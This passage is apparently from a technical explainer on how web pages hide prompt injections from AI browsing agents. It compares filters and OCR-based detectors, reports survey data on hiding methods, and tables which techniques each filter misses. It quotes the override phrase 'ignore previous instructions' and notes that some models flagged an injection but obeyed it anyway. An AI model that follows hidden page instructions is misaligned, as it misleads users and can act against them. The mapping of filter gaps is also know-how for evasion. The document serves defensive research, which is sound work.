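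They tested it on 1,000 samples, about 240 of which were attacks hidden with CSS. The extension stopped 89 attacks, or 13.1% of all attacks. Even if all 89 were CSS attacks, it caught only about 37% of that group. Some samples placed text behind other content, which the published algorithm doesn't check for. The later layers stopped all but six of the attacks that the extension missed.

The extension's first layer took an average of 0.06 milliseconds, compared with 288 for the cloud model. That time doesn't include loading the page, because a browser agent has to do that anyway. A fetch tool that sends a plain request would have to start a browser first, which would take most of the time.

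Lan and Kaul's extension also reacts more drastically than the other filters, because it ends the whole request when it finds hidden text. Many sites fade in each section as the visitor scrolls, so parts of an ordinary page can have zero opacity when it loads. The extension is meant not to flag accessibility labels or text further down the page. However, the paper's 1.7% false-alarm rate is for the third layer's rules about network requests, and the paper gives no separate figure for the extension.

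A browser script could also detect item I by calculating contrast, but it would first have to find the background colour. The paragraph's own background is transparent, so the script would have to go up the tree until it found an element with a background colour, and assume white if there was none. This doesn't work for text over a photograph or gradient, which has no single colour to compare with.

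### Comparing the text with the rendered page

The most general method doesn't need to know how the text was hidden. Murray's PhantomLint handles an HTML page as follows:

1. It renders the page as an image and divides the DOM's text into its separate text nodes.
2. A language-embedding model compares the words in each node with ten phrases typical of injections, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions or write a positive review.
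3. If part of a node is similar to one of the phrases, PhantomLint crops the image to the area that the node occupies and runs optical character recognition (OCR) on it.
4. It reports a hidden prompt if the suspicious words are in the HTML but missing from the OCR result.

Text positioned off the page doesn't appear in the image, so OCR doesn't find it and it counts as hidden. The same comparison works for white text, tiny type and text under a picture.

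PhantomLint detected the hidden prompt in all 26 test documents that Murray made, ten of which were HTML, and in all 113 real documents that had one. Murray had found most of the real documents by searching the web for wording that also appears in PhantomLint's list of phrases, so the perfect score applies to injections with familiar wording. Only 24 of the 113 were HTML, so the miss rate on such pages could be as high as about 12% (one-sided 95% confidence bound).

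To measure false alarms, Murray ran PhantomLint on 3,257 papers accepted by ICML, a machine-learning conference. It flagged three, all wrongly, for a false-alarm rate of 0.092%. The causes were non-English characters that the OCR misread and a passage in intentionally small type. The papers were all PDFs, so the rate may not apply to web pages, which contain far more hidden text.

The conference organisers had reported hidden prompts in some accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none. Either the authors had removed them from the published versions or PhantomLint missed them.

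On a 2021 laptop, PhantomLint averaged 68 seconds for each conference paper and 44 seconds for each of the shorter real documents. That is fast enough for checking a job application, but not for fetching a page while the user waits for an answer.

The phrase check reduces computation and false alarms because the tool doesn't run OCR on every closed menu. It also limits PhantomLint to detecting instructions. "Delivery is free" doesn't resemble any of the ten phrases, so PhantomLint would probably never compare the false prices on the example page with the image. The last column of this table shows what the OCR comparison should find if it ran on every passage.

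| Item | fetch-guard | OpenClaw's filter, as reported | Lan and Kaul's published style test | servo-fetch's script | OCR on every passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, inline `display:none` | Removes it | Removes it | Misses it | Flags it | Detects it |
| F, rule in `shop.css` | Misses it | Probably misses it | Misses it | Flags it | Detects it |
| G, `hidden` attribute | Not on its list | Not reported | Misses it | Flags it | Detects it |
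| H, inline `visibility:hidden` | Removes it | Removes it | Misses it | Flags it | Detects it |
| I, white type | Not on its list | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |
| J, one-pixel type | Not on its list | Misses it | Depends on what counts as zero | Misses it | Detects it |

### How real websites hide injections

A gap in a filter matters more if people often use the hiding method it misses. Khodayari and colleagues recorded where the 15,387 injections in their survey were and how the pages hid them. Most of the pages came from 1.2 billion URLs, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive. The rest came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers.

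| Where the injection was | Number |
|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 |
| Page elements | 4,608 |
| Structured data | 1,996 |
| Comments | 675 |
| Page metadata | 221 |

Headers, structured data, comments and metadata account for 70% of the total, and most text converters drop all four. Turndown is a partial exception because it prints the contents of scripts by default. Most of the structured data was in JSON blocks like item B, and 318 of the comments were inside JavaScript.

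The hidden-text filter therefore matters mainly for the 4,608 injections in page elements. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues opened the pages containing them in headless Chrome and waited 30 seconds for each page to finish rendering. By then, 1,583 of the injections had disappeared, and 86 were on pages that wouldn't load. Of the remaining 2,939 injections, 2,703 (92%) were hidden.

| Sign of hiding | Injections | Share of the 2,703 | Hosts |
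|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast below 4.5 | 2,397 | 88.7% | 54 |
| Another element on top | 1,860 | 68.8% | 37 |
| Outside the visible part of the page | 1,802 | 66.7% | 131 |
| Type of one pixel or less | 1,358 | 50.2% | 11 |
| Element one pixel or less in width or height | 851 | 31.5% | 27 |
| `display:none` or `visibility:hidden` | 281 | 10.4% | 18 |
| Clipping | 108 | 4.0% | 9 |
| Placed behind other layers | 29 | 1.1% | 3 |
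| Zero opacity | 20 | 0.7% | 3 |
| Large negative offset | 20 | 0.7% | 5 |

The numbers add up to 8,726, so the average hidden injection had more than three of these signs. The most common combination was small type, low contrast and an overlapping element. A filter needs to recognise only one of these methods to catch such an injection.

Most filters first check display, visibility and opacity, but these checks together would identify at most 301 of the 2,703 hidden injections, or 11%. Also checking for large negative offsets, as fetch-guard appears to do, would raise the maximum to 12%. A contrast check alone would find 89%. OpenClaw's filter therefore had gaps in its coverage of the methods used for most of the hidden injections, although its checks for transparent and zero-size text would have caught an unknown number of them.

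fetch-guard has a second chance to detect many of these injections. It searches the extracted text for patterns such as "ignore previous instructions", and 99% of the injections in the survey tried to override the model's task. This search adds a warning to the result but leaves the text in place. An optional strict mode also reports a high-risk page as an error, but the full result is still available.

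### What the counts leave uncertain

The survey counts every copy of an injection, and one template appeared 1,262 times on a single host. All 1,358 cases of tiny type came from 11 hosts, while `display:none` and `visibility:hidden` appeared on 18, so these two properties were more common than tiny type by number of hosts.

Some of the tests also counted text that a visitor could read. An element "outside the visible part of the page" may be further down, visible after scrolling. Counting such elements has little effect on the total number of hidden injections, because at most 306 of them lacked the low-contrast sign and could have depended on position alone. It could affect the number of sites much more, because at least 85 of the 139 hosts with hidden injections in page elements had no low-contrast case.

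The contrast test has a similar problem with legible grey small print (see the first section). A cookie notice over the page could also produce an overlap, since the browser tests which element is on top at a given point. A filter that copied these tests would delete ordinary text, so the 89% is the most a practical contrast filter could achieve.

Khodayari and colleagues found the injections by searching for 3,963 known phrases. This method misses instructions in other languages, subtle suggestions, anything embedded in an image, and injections that sites show only to AI agents. The researchers describe their count as a lower bound. People who write less obvious instructions may also hide them differently.

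About 78% of the injections came from the websites' own operators, and many were protests against AI training or tests for automated visitors. Only 13 tried to obtain secret information. The survey is therefore better evidence of how site owners address crawlers than of how someone trying to steal information would hide an instruction. The pages also predate report 48486, so they can't show whether anyone has adapted to the gaps it described.

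### Useful text that visitors don't see

Khodayari and colleagues suggest using invisibility as a warning sign, because 87% of the injections weren't visible. But most hidden text is harmless. In Common Crawl, the survey found injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion URLs, or about one in 124,000. Even if only a tenth of web pages had hidden text, and all the injections were on those pages, about one in 12,400 of them would contain an injection the survey could detect. If the survey had missed 99 of every 100 injected pages, the figure would still be about one in 124.

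squirrelscan's *Hidden text and links* likewise states that "most hiding is legitimate", and gives collapsed sections, closed dialogs and inactive tabs as examples. A shop might keep its returns policy in one tab and its overseas delivery prices in another. A filter that deleted both would leave the assistant to report that the page doesn't mention them, when the user could find them with a click.

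Labels for screen readers are even harder to tell apart from injections, because developers hide them in the same ways. *Bug 95*, a page on a web accessibility site, gives the usual style, which combines a one-pixel element with clipping. The survey counted both as signs of hiding. servo-fetch puts elements with this combination in a separate category so that a developer can keep them, but doing so also keeps any injection that uses the same style.

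*Implement hidden=until-found HTML attribute and beforematch event* (Arhar, 2022) describes `hidden="until-found"`, a newer HTML feature for collapsed text that the browser can still find when a visitor searches the page. It hides the text with `content-visibility:hidden` instead of `display:none`. Readability deletes these elements because they have a `hidden` attribute, while a script that checks only for `display:none` keeps them. The attribute marks text as meant to be found, which is a good reason to keep a help page's collapsed answers, but an attacker could also use it for an injection.

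Some filters also remove text that people can see. Like Readability, fetch-guard deletes `aria-hidden` elements even if they are visible. *nab 0.10.3*, the code of another fetch tool, assigns readable text in these elements its "Block" severity on the grounds that the text's author meant it for a non-human audience. But visible text in these elements is meant for people, since only sighted visitors receive it.

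The best argument for removing hidden text is that an agent that can send email or run commands could do serious harm by obeying a hidden instruction, while losing a delivery price from a closed tab is an inconvenience. Developers can reduce the loss by having a browser open tabs and collapsed sections before the filter runs. The filter would then keep text that a visitor can reveal, and any text still invisible after every control has been opened would be much more suspicious.

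### Labelling hidden text instead of deleting it

Deletion also destroys evidence that someone tampered with the page. In the earbuds trial, Claude, Grok and Kimi could warn the user about the off-screen instruction only because they had received it. If a filter had silently deleted it, the user would have received a summary with no warning that the review's publisher was trying to rig the answer.

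fetch-guard keeps some evidence by returning a tally of what it removed. But it scans for injection patterns only after deleting hidden elements and extracting the article. A page from which it has removed an injection can therefore be marked "OK", with a tally much like that of a page with a few closed menus. Running the same scan before the deletion would fix this.

A converter could also pass hidden text on with a label. The script in servo-fetch gives each hidden element an identifier and one or more reasons it is hidden, such as zero opacity or clipping, without removing it. A scan in `nab` also reports what it finds and leaves the page unchanged. A converter could use such results to put "not visible when the page loaded" before item F. This would be especially useful for a false price, which a general warning against following commands doesn't address. The model could still use the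 contents of a closed tab and give less weight to an old offer.

Labels work only if the model takes them into account. Some models in Khodayari and colleagues' experiment pointed out an injection and then followed it anyway. None of the experiments in the previous section tested labels on individual hidden passages. Hidden menus would also take up space in the model's context. A page could add false labels, so the real ones would need a random code like the one fetch-guard puts in the tags around the whole text.

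A fetch tool could avoid most of these problems by keeping the hidden text out of the main model's context and returning a short report on it. On the shop page, for example, the model would receive "Delivery costs £5." and a note that the page contained six more passages about delivery that visitors couldn't see. The user could then ask to inspect them.
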